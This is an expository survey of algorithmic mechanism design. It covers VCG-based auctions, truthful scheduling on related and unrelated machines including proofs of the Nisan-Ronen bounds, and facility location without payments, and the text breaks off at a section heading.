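Lehmann and colleagues prove that no payments can make the greedy allocation strategyproof when a bidder is interested in two different bundles. Their proof ranks bids by the amount bid per good, but it also works if each bid is divided by the square root of the number of goods. Suppose Dana bids 10 for $\{a\}$, and Gita values $\{b\}$ at less than 10 and also has a value for $\{a,b\}$. The greedy rule gives Gita both goods if she reports more than $10\sqrt{2}$, about 14.1, for the pair, and only $b$ if she reports less.

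Gita's payment can depend on her reports only through the bundle she gets, or she would choose whichever report made that bundle cheapest. Let $d$ be the extra charge for getting both goods instead of $b$ alone. If the pair is worth just over 14.1 to her and $b$ alone almost 10, the rule gives her both, so she will report honestly only if $d$ is at most about 4.1. If the pair is worth just under 14.1 and $b$ alone is worth nothing, the rule gives her only $b$, so she will report honestly only if $d$ is at least about 14.1. No charge satisfies both conditions, because Gita's choice depends on the difference between her two values and the greedy rule uses only her value for the pair.

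### Why inexact algorithms break VCG payments

The VCG formula allows agents to value outcomes in any way, including the way Gita does, but Nisan and Ronen show that looking for a better approximation algorithm to use with it nearly always fails. They call a mechanism *VCG-based* if it computes VCG payments from the results of some algorithm, exact or not. In such a mechanism, as in the VCG proof, an agent's utility rises and falls with the total value of the outcome, so the only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome.

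An algorithm's *range* is the set of all outcomes it can return, across all possible reports. Nisan and Ronen prove that a VCG-based combinatorial auction is strategyproof only if its algorithm always returns the best outcome in its range, apart from exceptional cases involving ties. This is surprising because strategyproofness only prevents an agent from gaining by lying alone, and several agents might have to lie at once to reach a better outcome.

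The proof gets around this by changing one report at a time. Suppose that on the honest valuations $v$ the algorithm returns $x$, although some other reports $w$ lead to a better outcome $y$. For each agent, define a valuation $z_i$ that agrees with $v_i$ except that any bundle containing the agent's share of $y$ is worth an enormous sum. Start from $w$, where the outcome is $y$, and switch the agents to their $z_i$ one by one. The outcome must remain $y$ at every step, because otherwise the agent who has just switched would gain by lying either before or after the switch. Then change the agents one by one from $z_i$ to $v_i$. At each step $y$ is still the best outcome in the range, and the agent who has just changed could bring it back by reporting $z_i$. Strategyproofness therefore keeps the outcome at $y$ all the way to $v$, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm returns $x$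 on $v$.

It follows that a strategyproof VCG-based auction with an inexact algorithm sometimes absurdly denies a bidder a good that no one else wants. If the algorithm is not optimal, its range lacks some allocation. Suppose each bidder wants exactly the bundle that the missing allocation would provide. These bundles do not overlap, yet the algorithm cannot give every bidder theirs. Most natural algorithms, including greedy ones, would get this easy case right, so they cannot be strategyproof with VCG payments.

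For many cost-minimization problems, the result is worse. Nisan and Ronen give the example of broadcasting a film over a network whose links have different owners, each with a private cost. Suppose that on some input, a strategyproof VCG-based mechanism doesn't choose the cheapest set of links. As the owners outside that set report higher costs, the mechanism still can't choose it, so the mechanism's total cost can grow without limit while the optimum stays the same.

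The theorem's proof requires valuations that can be arbitrarily large, and Nisan and Ronen did not know whether the result holds for bounded valuations or randomized algorithms. They also propose the *second-chance mechanism* for use with inexact algorithms. Each agent reports a valuation and may also submit an appeal, a procedure that suggests different inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism keeps the best result according to the reported valuations. An agent who knows of a useful lie can put it into the appeal and report honestly. This is weaker than strategyproofness because the argument covers only lies that the agent has thought of.

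### Optimizing exactly over fewer outcomes

The theorem also shows which algorithms do work with VCG payments. A designer can choose a limited set of outcomes before seeing any reports, then find the best one in that set exactly. This is an ordinary VCG mechanism for a smaller problem, so it is strategyproof for any bidder valuations. It loses welfare only when the best outcome overall is outside the set.

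The crudest version sells all the goods together to the highest bidder. The optimum has at most $\min(n, k)$ winners, and none of them values their bundle at more than the winning bid for all the goods, so the ratio is at most $\min(n, k)$.

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen describe a much better restriction that Dobzinski and Nisan found for auctions of many identical units. With $m$ units and $n$ bidders, the auctioneer sells only in blocks of $m/n^2$ units. For example, a million units and ten bidders give 100 blocks of 10,000. The auctioneer can find the best division of the $n^2$ blocks quickly, however large $m$ is, by working out the best division among the first two bidders, then the first three, and so on.

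This auction always gets at least half of the best value. In the best unrestricted allocation, the bidder who gets the most units gets at least $m/n$. If that bidder accounts for at least half of the total value, selling everything to that bidder achieves this. Otherwise, the other bidders account for more than half of the value, and the first bidder's units can be used to round their shares up to whole blocks. Each of them needs less than one block, so $m/n$ units are enough, and the rounding doesn't reduce their value.

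Dobzinski and Nisan also proved that optimizing over a restricted set of outcomes can't guarantee more than half of the best value under the same time limit. Dobzinski and Dughmi get 99% of the best value on average by optimizing over a fixed set of lotteries over allocations, instead of a fixed set of allocations. Their mechanism is strategyproof in expectation.

Restricting the outcomes is much less effective when the goods are all different. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu, 2024) reports that, in every setting studied before, the technique nevertheless gives the best known guarantees among deterministic strategyproof auctions that use polynomial communication. For the two classes of valuations it covers, the ratios grow roughly as $\sqrt{k/\log k}$ and $k/\log k$. In some auctions of this kind, ordinary polynomial-time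 algorithms do provably better than strategyproof ones.

### Machines that differ only in speed

Scheduling on *related machines* is the best-studied case in which honesty and fast computation are compatible. Everyone knows the size $p_j$ of each job $j$, but only the owner of machine $i$ knows its speed $s_i$. Job $j$ takes $p_j/s_i$ hours on machine $i$, and the designer wants to minimize the makespan. The owner's private information is a single number, the machine's cost per unit of work, $c_i = 1/s_i$. The designer pays the owner, whose profit is the payment minus $c_i$ times the work assigned.

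Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, show which scheduling rules a designer can make strategyproof. With the other reports fixed, let $w(c)$ be the work that a machine gets when it reports a cost of $c$. Suitable payments exist if and only if $w$ never rises as $c$ rises, which is the same monotonicity as in the greedy auction. Suppose that reporting a higher cost $y$ brought a machine $\Delta$ more units of work than reporting a lower cost $x$. A machine with cost $y$ would report truthfully only if reporting $y$ paid at least $y\Delta$ more than reporting $x$, and a machine with cost $x$ would do so only if it paid at most $x\Delta$ more. No payments can meet both conditions, because $x\Delta < y\Delta$.

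When $w$ is monotone, the following payment works, provided that the integral is finite:

$$P(c) = c\,w(c) + \int_c^\infty w(u)\,du .$$

The first term covers the machine's reported cost, and the integral is an honest machine's profit. If there is only one job, the machine with the lowest reported cost gets it and is paid the second-lowest reported cost.

Common scheduling rules fail the test. Suppose a rule takes jobs of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1 in that order and gives each to whichever of two almost equally fast machines would finish it sooner. The faster machine gets the job of size 2, and the slower one gets the other two, for a total of 2.2. A machine can therefore get more work by claiming to be slightly slower than its rival, so no payments can make the rule strategyproof.

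Archer and Tardos show that the optimal rule passes the test if it breaks ties among the best schedules in a fixed way. Suppose a machine claims to be slower than before. If the makespan of the old schedule stays the same, that schedule is still the best and the rule keeps it. If the makespan rises, this machine must now be the last to finish in the old schedule. The new best schedule finishes no later than that, so it cannot give the machine more work than before. With unlimited computing, then, requiring honesty does not increase the makespan, and $R = 1$.

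Finding the optimal schedule is NP-hard, but the problem would be easy to approximate if the machines were honest. Hochbaum and Shmoys had found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a family of algorithms that contains, for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of at most $1+\varepsilon$. The scheme isn't monotone, so it was unclear how much worse a polynomial-time strategyproof mechanism would have to be. Any proof that it had to be worse would have needed an assumption like P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, the strategyproof optimum could be computed in polynomial time.

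Archer and Tardos first achieved a ratio of 3. Their mechanism starts by allowing jobs to be split and fills the machines in order of speed, fastest first. Each machine ends up with some whole jobs and pieces of at most two others. The mechanism then gives each split job to one of its machines at random, with probabilities equal to the fractions. Each machine gets at most two of these split jobs, and either one alone would fit within the time limit, so the makespan is at most three times the optimum. On average, each machine's work equals its share in the split schedule, which falls if it claims to be slower. The mechanism assigns split jobs at random only so that machines have no reason to lie. Always giving a split job to the faster of its machines would have led to a ratio of 2, but that rule isn't monotone.

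Archer later lowered the randomized mechanism's ratio to 2, while the ratio for deterministic mechanisms fell from 5 to 3 and then to 2.8. *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents* (Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) closed the gap with a randomized mechanism, first presented in 2008, that is strategyproof in expectation and achieves a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$.

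They identified two reasons why earlier approximation schemes were not monotone. The set of schedules that the algorithm considered changed with the reported speeds, and the algorithm compared those schedules using rounded job sizes, so a small change in one speed could have unpredictable effects. Their mechanism starts with a set of ways to divide the jobs into piles, and this set does not depend on the speeds. For each division, it gives the largest pile to the fastest machine, the next largest to the second fastest, and so on. It then selects the best division in the set. They prove that this procedure is monotone for any initial set. VCG payments do not apply to the makespan, but here too, optimizing exactly over a set chosen in advance makes it safe for machines to report their speeds honestly.

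*A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines* (Christodoulou and Kovács, 2009) achieves the same ratio without randomization. It uses exact job sizes instead of averaging jobs of similar size, and fixes the order in which similar jobs go to the machines. *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines* (Epstein, Levin and van Stee, 2012) avoids rounding altogether, and its method also works for other objectives, such as making the least busy machine as busy as possible.

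Requiring honest reporting therefore does not worsen the ratio that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve for the makespan on related machines, but it costs the designer money because the payments include a profit for the machines. Archer and Tardos show that the total payment in their first mechanism exceeds the machines' actual costs by at most a logarithmic factor, unless one machine dominates the total processing power. The approximation schemes are also far from practical, and Christodoulou and Kovács describe their result as being of "purely theoretical interest".

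This compatibility depends on the objective. Suppose the designer wants to minimize the sum of the jobs' finishing times, weighted by urgency. Two machines of nearly equal speed get one job each, and one job is small and urgent while the other is slightly larger and much less urgent. The faster machine should take the urgent job, so a machine that speeds up enough to become the faster one gets less work, and the optimal rule isn't monotone. Archer and Tardos prove that no strategyproof mechanism for this objective can have a ratio below $2/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.15, even with unlimited computing power. The loss is far greater for the makespan on machines with arbitrary job times, where *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) proves that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below the number of machines.

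## When payments are allowed but honesty still rules out the optimum

When machines differ only in speed, each owner has one private number, and a strategyproof mechanism can reach the best makespan. Real machines often differ in more than speed. One may render images quickly but sort records slowly, and another may do the reverse. Scheduling on *unrelated machines* covers such cases. Machine $i$ takes $t_{ij}$ hours for job $j$, the times can follow any pattern, and only the machine's owner knows them. The owner's utility is the payment minus the hours the machine works. Nisan and Ronen posed this problem in 1999. The designer wants the smallest makespan, regardless of the total payment.

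### Why VCG does not help

The VCG mechanism maximizes total value, which here means it minimizes the total hours worked. It gives each job to the machine with the shortest reported time for it and pays the owner the second-shortest reported time. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example with $n$ machines and $n$ jobs, where each job takes 1 hour on machine 1 and $1+\varepsilon$ hours on any other machine. VCG puts all the jobs on machine 1, which takes $n$ hours to finish them, although giving each machine one job would take only $1+\varepsilon$ hours. With ten machines and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the VCG schedule takes 10 hours instead of 1.01. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of VCG's finishing time to the shortest possible one approaches $n$.

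The ratio of VCG's makespan to the best possible makespan never exceeds $n$, the number of machines. A schedule's makespan is at most its total hours, and VCG minimizes total hours, so VCG's makespan is at most the total hours of the schedule with the best makespan. No machine in that schedule runs longer than the best makespan, so its total hours are at most $n$ times that makespan. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below $n$, even with unlimited computing power.

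### Weak monotonicity

Proving such a statement requires knowing which allocation rules a designer can make strategyproof. We consider one owner and keep the other owners' reports fixed.

Write $x$ for the list of jobs that a machine gets when its owner reports the times $t$, with a 1 for each job it gets and a 0 for each job it doesn't, and let $p$ be the payment. Let $x'$ and $p'$ be the jobs and payment for a different report $t'$. An owner whose true times are $t$ must not gain by reporting $t'$, and the reverse must also hold:

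$$p - t\cdot x \;\ge\; p' - t\cdot x', \qquad p' - t'\cdot x' \;\ge\; p - t'\cdot x .$$

Adding the two inequalities eliminates the payments and leaves

$$(t-t')\cdot(x-x') \;\le\; 0 .$$

This condition is called *weak monotonicity*. With a single job, it means that a machine that would lose the job cannot win it by reporting a longer time. With several jobs, it restricts only the sum, so a machine may lose one job and gain another. Christodoulou and colleagues recount that Saks and Yu proved the condition is also sufficient for this problem, meaning that every weakly monotone allocation rule has payments that make it strategyproof. A designer can therefore search for weakly monotone rules first and work out the payments later.

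Nisan and Ronen drew a consequence that most later proofs use. If a machine's times fall for every job it has and rise for every job it doesn't have, while the other machines' times stay the same, the machine keeps exactly the same jobs. If it lost a job whose time had fallen, or gained one whose time had risen, that job would add a positive term to the sum above. No job can add a negative term, so the sum would be positive, which weak monotonicity forbids.

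### No deterministic mechanism beats 2

Take two machines and four jobs, each of which takes 1 hour on either machine. Suppose the mechanism gives jobs $a$ and $b$ to machine 1 and jobs $c$ and $d$ to machine 2. This is optimal, with a makespan of 2 hours.

Now suppose that machine 1's true times are $\varepsilon$ for $a$ and $b$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for $c$ and $d$. The best schedule also gives it $c$, for a makespan of $1+3\varepsilon$. But its times have fallen for the jobs it had and risen for the others, so a strategyproof mechanism must still give it exactly $a$ and $b$. Machine 2 then does both $c$ and $d$, and the makespan is still 2. The ratio is $2/(1+3\varepsilon)$, which approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

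Payments cannot solve this. Machine 1's owner would need at least $1+\varepsilon$ in extra payment to take on $c$ too when the new times are true, but any extra payment above 1 would lead the owner to claim the new times when the original ones are true.

If the mechanism instead gives all four equal jobs to one machine, the makespan is 4 rather than 2, so the ratio is 2. If it gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ to machine 1 and $d$ to machine 2, we can lower machine 2's time for $d$ almost to zero, then do the same with machine 1's time for $a$. With tiny changes to the other times, the allocation stays the same after each step. Machine 1 is left with two jobs of about an hour each, while the best schedule would give one of them to machine 2 and finish in about 1 hour.

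VCG's ratio for two machines is also 2, so this settles that case. The lower bound of 2 holds for more machines too, because the extra ones can be too slow to use. But VCG's ratio grows with the number of machines, so a wide gap remained between the lower bound and what VCG achieves.

### From 2 to the number of machines

Christodoulou and colleagues made the first improvement in 2007, to $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, for three or more machines. In their construction, each of three machines has a private job that only it can do in a reasonable time, and which initially takes no time. Two other jobs each take 1 hour on machine 1 and $\sqrt2$ hours on either of the other machines. Christodoulou and colleagues show that a mechanism with a ratio below $1+\sqrt2$ must give both of these jobs to machine 1. They then raise the time of machine 1's private job from 0 to $\sqrt2$ hours. Machine 1 still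 has to do it, and by weak monotonicity it also keeps the other two jobs, so it works for $2+\sqrt2$ hours. The best schedule gives one of those two jobs to each of the other machines and takes $\sqrt2$ hours, so the ratio is $1+\sqrt2$.

Koutsoupias and Vidali soon raised the bound to $1+\varphi$, about 2.618, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio. The next improvement came more than a decade later, when Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças (2020) raised the bound to about 2.755 in *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling*. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2020) raised it to 3 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling*. None of these results ruled out a mechanism with a ratio of, say, 4 for every number of machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács ruled it out in 2021 with a bound of $1+\sqrt{n-1}$, which Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) describe as a breakthrough in *Tight Analysis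 of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Two years later, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

That proof uses a *star*, in which one machine is the root and the other $n-1$ are leaves. For each leaf, there is one job that only the root and that leaf can do in a reasonable time, and the leaf needs $z$ hours for it. With all other times fixed, a deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a threshold for each job. The root gets the job if its time for that job is below the threshold and doesn't get it if its time is above.

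Suppose the thresholds add up to $(n-1)z$, and the root keeps all the jobs when its times rise to just below all the thresholds at once. The root then works for about $(n-1)z$ hours, but the leaves could finish the jobs in $z$ hours. Adding a private job of $z$ hours for the root brings its total to about $nz$ without lengthening the best schedule, so the ratio is about $n$.

Some machine must have such high thresholds if each threshold is a fixed multiple of the other machine's time. Suppose that machine $i$ wins a job against machine $j$ whenever it needs less than $c$ times as long as $j$. Then $j$ wins against $i$ whenever it needs less than $1/c$ times as long as $i$. The sum $c + 1/c$ is at least 2, so the factors average at least 1 over all pairs of machines. At least one machine therefore has factors that add up to $n-1$ or more, and that machine can be the root.

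General mechanisms are harder to handle because the threshold for one job can depend on the root's times for the others. For example, the root might keep either of two jobs when only that job's time rises to its threshold, but lose one of them when both times rise. The proof therefore puts many parallel jobs between each pair of machines. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács show that with enough parallel jobs, it is always possible to pick one per leaf so that the root keeps all of them.

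### Lotteries halve the loss

Randomized mechanisms can do better. Nisan and Ronen gave a universally strategyproof mechanism for two machines with a ratio of 7/4. For $n$ machines, Lu and Yu achieved about $0.837n$ with universally strategyproof mechanisms and $(n+5)/2$ with mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation. The best lower bound, from Mu'alem and Schapira, was $2-1/n$, which stays below 2 for any number of machines. For more than two decades, no one could rule out a randomized mechanism with a constant ratio.

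*Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, September 2026) ended that hope for universally strategyproof mechanisms that draw from a discrete distribution. It proved a lower bound of $(3/2-\sqrt2)(n-1)$, about $0.086(n-1)$, for these mechanisms. The bound grows with the number of machines, $n$, but it is higher than the old one only from 24 machines on, and it does not cover mechanisms that are strategyproof only in expectation.

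In November, three papers proved a lower bound of $(n+1)/2$ for all randomized strategyproof mechanisms, including those that are strategyproof only in expectation. The September team wrote one of them, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), and developed the proof in extensive discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6. Li wrote the second and states that ChatGPT discovered the main proof. Wang and colleagues wrote the third, with help from GPT-6 Astra on the proofs and the writing.

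All three papers work with probabilities instead of individual lotteries, treating a machine that gets a job with probability 0.3 as doing 30% of the job. Replacing every probability with a share and every payment with its average turns a mechanism that is strategyproof in expectation into a deterministic strategyproof mechanism for jobs that can be split. Each machine's load is then its average load under the lottery, which cannot exceed the average makespan. A lower bound for mechanisms that split jobs therefore applies to lotteries too, as long as the benchmark is still the best schedule of whole jobs.

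### The star again

The hard instance is again a star. The root has a private job that takes 1 hour. Each leaf has a job that takes 1 hour on that leaf or on the root, and extremely long anywhere else. If every leaf does its own job and the root does only its private one, all the work is done after 1 hour.

Consider a mechanism that decides about each job by looking only at the reported times for that job. For a job between the root and a leaf, it sees two machines that both need 1 hour. If it has no favourites, each machine gets the job with probability 1/2, and the root's expected load is

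$$1+\frac{n-1}{2}=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

Favouring some machines doesn't help. The two probabilities for each pair of machines add up to 1, so some machine's probabilities against all the others add up to at least $(n-1)/2$. The bound follows with that machine as the root. Averaging also explains the factor of two between lotteries and deterministic mechanisms, since the shares $w$ and $1-w$ average 1/2, while the deterministic factors $c$ and $1/c$ average at least 1.

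Researchers already knew this bound for mechanisms that treat each job separately. The new proofs show that a strategyproof mechanism cannot do better by allocating the jobs jointly and shifting work from an overloaded root to the leaves.

The main step starts from a consequence of strategyproofness. If a machine's time for a job rises slightly, its owner's profit falls at a rate equal to the machine's share of that job. Since the shares of each job add up to 1, these rates do too. Anastasiadis and colleagues apply this to two machines that compete for two jobs. Let $t_1,t_2$ be the first machine's times and $s_1,s_2$ the second machine's. For the first machine, take the profit that its owner loses because these times are not zero, and subtract the loss that each job would cause on its own. Call the remainder $A$, and define $B$ in the same way for the second machine. $A$ and $B$ measure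 how far the mechanism's treatment of one job depends on the other. The rates add up to 1 whether the jobs come together or separately, so the differences cancel:

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t_h}+\frac{\partial B}{\partial s_h}=0 \qquad (h=1,2).$$

Next, multiply both equations by the decaying weight $e^{-\alpha_1t_1-\alpha_2t_2-\gamma_1s_1-\gamma_2s_2}$ and integrate over all possible times. Provided that $A$ and $B$ vanish when one of the machine's own times is zero, integration by parts turns each derivative into a multiplication:

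$$\alpha_h\hat A+\gamma_h\hat B=0 \qquad (h=1,2),$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are the weighted integrals. These are two equations for two numbers, and unless $\alpha_1/\gamma_1=\alpha_2/\gamma_2$, the only solution is $\hat A=\hat B=0$. Since this holds for almost every choice of weights, $A$ and $B$ are themselves zero almost everywhere.

Not every mechanism satisfies the condition at zero. To obtain it, Anastasiadis and colleagues add many extra jobs that some machine can do in no time, and average the mechanism over different numbers of them. The averaged mechanism is still strategyproof and, in the limit, its ratio is no worse than the original's, so a lower bound on its ratio also applies to the original.

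Li and Wang and colleagues use the same kind of argument for $n$ machines. There is one unknown per machine and one equation per job, so joint effects involving $n$ or more jobs must vanish. Effects among fewer jobs can remain, and each paper deals with them differently.

Li adds more jobs. With three machines, only effects between two jobs remain, so the probability that a machine gets job 1 is its probability when job 1 is alone, plus one correction for each other job. If the times of the $m-1$ other jobs are drawn at random from the same distribution, the expected probability changes by $m-1$ times the average correction. A probability must stay between 0 and 1 however large $m$ is, so the average correction must be zero. This holds for a wide enough range of distributions that the corrections themselves must be zero for almost all times.

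Wang and colleagues allow for the remaining effects and show that they are not large enough to matter. They choose the root at random, replace each job in the star with many small ones, and include each small job with probability $\rho$. When $\rho$ is tiny, there is rarely more than one job, and the root's expected load is about $\rho(n+1)/2$. When $\rho$ is somewhat larger, many jobs are present, and a good schedule can spread them so that the makespan is only about $\rho$. But the root's expected load is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $n-1$, however small the jobs are, so it cannot change quickly enough and stays close to $\rho(n+1)/2$.

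Anastasiadis and colleagues put $\ell$ parallel jobs between each pair of machines. They prove that the root keeps at least a fraction $(1-1/\ell)^{n-2}$ of the share it would have if the mechanism treated every job separately. This fraction approaches 1 as $\ell$ grows.

All these proofs apply only to mechanisms whose guarantee holds for any number of jobs, so they do not limit what is possible with few jobs. With a single job, for example, VCG gives the best schedule.

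### Mechanisms that reach the bound

The mechanisms that match the bound are simple by comparison. For each job, Lu and Yu consider only machines that need at most twice as long as the fastest, and choose one with probability proportional to $1/t_{ij}^2$. A machine that needs 1 hour is four times as likely to get the job as one that needs 2 hours. Reporting a shorter time never lowers a machine's probability, so suitable payments make the rule strategyproof.

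To see why no machine's expected load exceeds $(n+1)/2$ times the best makespan, take a job that the best schedule puts on machine $s$, and let $t_s$ be its time there. Another machine that needs $t_i$ hours gets the job with probability at most $t_s^2/(t_i^2+t_s^2)$, so the job adds at most

$$\frac{t_i\,t_s^2}{t_i^2+t_s^2}\;\le\;\frac{t_s}{2}$$

to that machine's expected load. (The limit of $t_s/2$ also holds when machine $s$ is too slow for the rule to consider.) A machine's own jobs in the best schedule add at most the best makespan to its expected load, and the jobs of each of the other $n-1$ machines add at most half of it.

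If jobs can be split, these probabilities can be used directly as the shares. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács had already achieved a ratio of $(n+1)/2$ for such jobs with a similar rule, so the new lower bound shows that their mechanism is optimal. If jobs must stay whole, chance can give one machine more than its expected load, so the expected makespan can exceed the highest expected load.

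Anastasiadis and colleagues accept this extra loss in return for universal strategyproofness. For each job, their mechanism draws a random number for every machine from an exponential distribution, multiplies it by the square of the machine's reported time, and gives the job to the machine with the smallest product. This produces Lu and Yu's probabilities. For any fixed random numbers, a machine can never lose a job by reporting a shorter time, so an owner who knows the numbers still has no reason to lie. Anastasiadis and colleagues prove a ratio of at most $(n+1)/2+2\sqrt{n\ln n}+2$. The leading term is the best possible, but the other terms add substantially to the bound unless there are very many machines. The guarantee is about 95 for 100 machines and about 669 for 1,000.

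Li removes the extra loss by coordinating the draws. Suppose that two jobs each take 1 hour on either of two machines. If a separate coin toss decides each job, both land on the same machine half the time, and the expected makespan is 1.5 hours. If a single toss instead chooses between the two schedules that separate the jobs, each machine still gets each job with the same probability, but the makespan is always 1 hour. Owners who care only about their average result have the same incentives either way. For larger problems, Li lists each machine's jobs from longest to shortest, divides the list into slots that each have a total probability of 1, and draws the whole schedule so that the machine gets at most one job per slot. The machine's load then varies by at most the length of its longest possible job. This achieves exactly $(n+1)/2$ for seven or more machines.

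The table below gives Li's results for fewer machines, with two other columns for the best possible ratios for deterministic mechanisms and for jobs that can be split.

| Machines | Deterministic | Strategyproof in expectation | Jobs that can be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.506 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | between 2.5 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | between 3 and 3.28 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | between 3.5 and 3.63 | 3.5 |
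| 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

With two machines, the approximation ratio is slightly worse when jobs must stay whole than when they can be split. Its exact value for whole jobs is 1.505995705…, the solution of an optimization problem over all rules that assign each job based on the ratio of its times on the two machines. For three machines, Li proves that the mechanism achieves a ratio of 2, using a computer to check 90,791 cases in exact arithmetic. The results for seven or more machines do not rely on such checks.

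### What computing contributes

If the owners were honest, a polynomial-time algorithm by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos would come within a factor of 2 of the optimum for any number of machines. With 100 machines, computational hardness therefore worsens the result by at most a factor of 2, while the need for honest reports worsens it by a factor of 50.5 with lotteries and 100 without them.

The contrast is greater still when jobs can be split. The best schedule is then the solution of a linear program, which a computer can find in polynomial time:

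$$\min T \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij}=1 \text{ for each job } j,\quad \sum_j t_{ij}x_{ij}\le T \text{ for each machine } i,\quad x_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

Computing causes no loss at all here, yet no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below $(n+1)/2$.

Once reports have to be honest, limits on computing time do not increase the loss for whole jobs either. VCG runs in polynomial time and has the best ratio of any deterministic strategyproof mechanism. Li's mechanism for seven or more machines runs in expected polynomial time and is the best possible among mechanisms that are strategyproof in expectation. In both cases $R = R_{\text{poly}}$, so the entire loss comes from incentives.

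### Weaker assumptions

The bounds depend on how much an owner can misreport. Suppose every job takes one of two publicly known times on every machine, "low" or "high", and the owner's only secret is which jobs are which. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* recounts that Lavi and Swamy found a deterministic strategyproof mechanism for this case with a ratio of 2 for any number of machines, and proved that no such mechanism can have a ratio below 1.1. A prediction of all the times can also help. Anastasiadis and colleagues cite a deterministic mechanism by Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan whose ratio is constant if the prediction is accurate, and at worst proportional to $n$ if it isn't.

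A designer might instead know the probability distribution of the times and require only that honesty be best on average under it. Mu'alem (2026), in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling*, shows that some loss still remains, even with only two machines and two jobs. Machine 2 needs 2 hours for job 1 and far too long for job 2, so machine 1 always has to do job 2. Machine 1 is in one of two equally likely conditions. In the first, it needs 1 hour for job 1 and almost no time for job 2. In the second, it needs slightly less than 1 hour for job 1 and 2 hours for job 2.

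The best schedule gives machine 1 both jobs in the first condition, for a makespan of about 1 hour, and moves job 1 to machine 2 in the second, for a makespan of 2 hours. The average is about 1.5 hours. But machine 1 does job 2 in both conditions, so only job 1 can affect what machine 1's owner reports. This schedule would take job 1 away from machine 1 exactly when machine 1 is slightly faster at it, which weak monotonicity forbids. If machine 1 keeps job 1 in both conditions, the makespans are about 1 and 3 hours. If machine 2 always does job 1, both are 2 hours. The average is about 2 hours either way, and Mu'alem proves that no lottery improves on it, so the ratio of the averages approaches 4/3.

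## When payments are not allowed: placing facilities on a line

No payments can make the best schedule on unrelated machines strategyproof. Payments would make it strategyproof to choose the best site for a town library, but the town may have no way to charge residents based on where they say they live. Procaccia and Tennenholtz used this facility location problem as their case study of approximation without money.

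Each of $n$ agents has a private location $x_i$ on a line. The mechanism maps the reported locations to a site $y$, and agent $i$'s cost is the distance $|y-x_i|$. The line can be a street or a political scale. Procaccia and Tennenholtz mention voters who each have an ideal rate of national income tax between 0 and 50%. A government would be unlikely to charge them for their answers.

### The median

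The *median*, the location of the middle agent when the agents are ordered from left to right, minimizes the social cost. Moving the library away from the median takes it further from more than half of the agents and closer to fewer than half, so the total distance rises. With an even number of agents, every point between the two middle agents is equally good, and the rule can always choose the location of the left one.

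The median is also strategyproof. An agent who lives to the left of the median can move the library only by claiming to live to the right of it, which pushes the library further away. With residents at 0, 2 and 10, the library goes to 2, and the resident at 10 could claim to live at 1,000 without moving it. No group of agents can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Strategyproofness therefore requires no payments and no loss of optimality here.

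The argument works whenever agents have *single-peaked preferences*, even if their costs do not equal distances. Preferences are single-peaked if each agent has a favourite point and, of two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. The economist Duncan Black developed the theory of majority voting for such preferences in the 1940s. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because the agents' preferences are single-peaked.

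Hervé Moulin later described all the deterministic strategyproof rules that treat agents alike. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) explains that each rule adds fixed "phantom" reports to the real ones and takes the median of them all. For example, with three residents and two phantoms at the far left of the street, the median of the five is the leftmost resident's report.

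Cheng and Zhou (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*, report that the median's guarantees on a line also hold on road networks without loops. If the network contains a loop, a deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose any point must always pick the same agent's preferred point whenever everyone lives on the loop. The best deterministic ratio then rises from 1 to $n-1$. Building at the home of a randomly chosen agent lowers the ratio to $2-2/n$.

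### The midpoint

The midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost agents minimizes the maximum cost, but either of them can move it closer to themselves by exaggerating their location. A designer can prevent this by always building at the leftmost reported location, which is one of Moulin's rules. The rightmost agent then travels the full distance between the two outermost agents, which is twice the optimal maximum cost, so the approximation ratio is 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio.

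Suppose a rule had a ratio below 2. With agents at 0 and 1, it would have to build strictly between them. Say it builds at $c$, where $c$ is at least 1/2 (the other case is symmetric). Now suppose the second agent is at $c$ instead of 1. Building at 0 or $c$ would give a maximum cost of $c$, twice the optimum of $c/2$, so the rule must build strictly between 0 and $c$. But the agent at $c$ can then move the facility to $c$ by reporting 1, so the rule is not strategyproof. Additional agents at 1/2 do not change the argument.

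### A lottery over three sites

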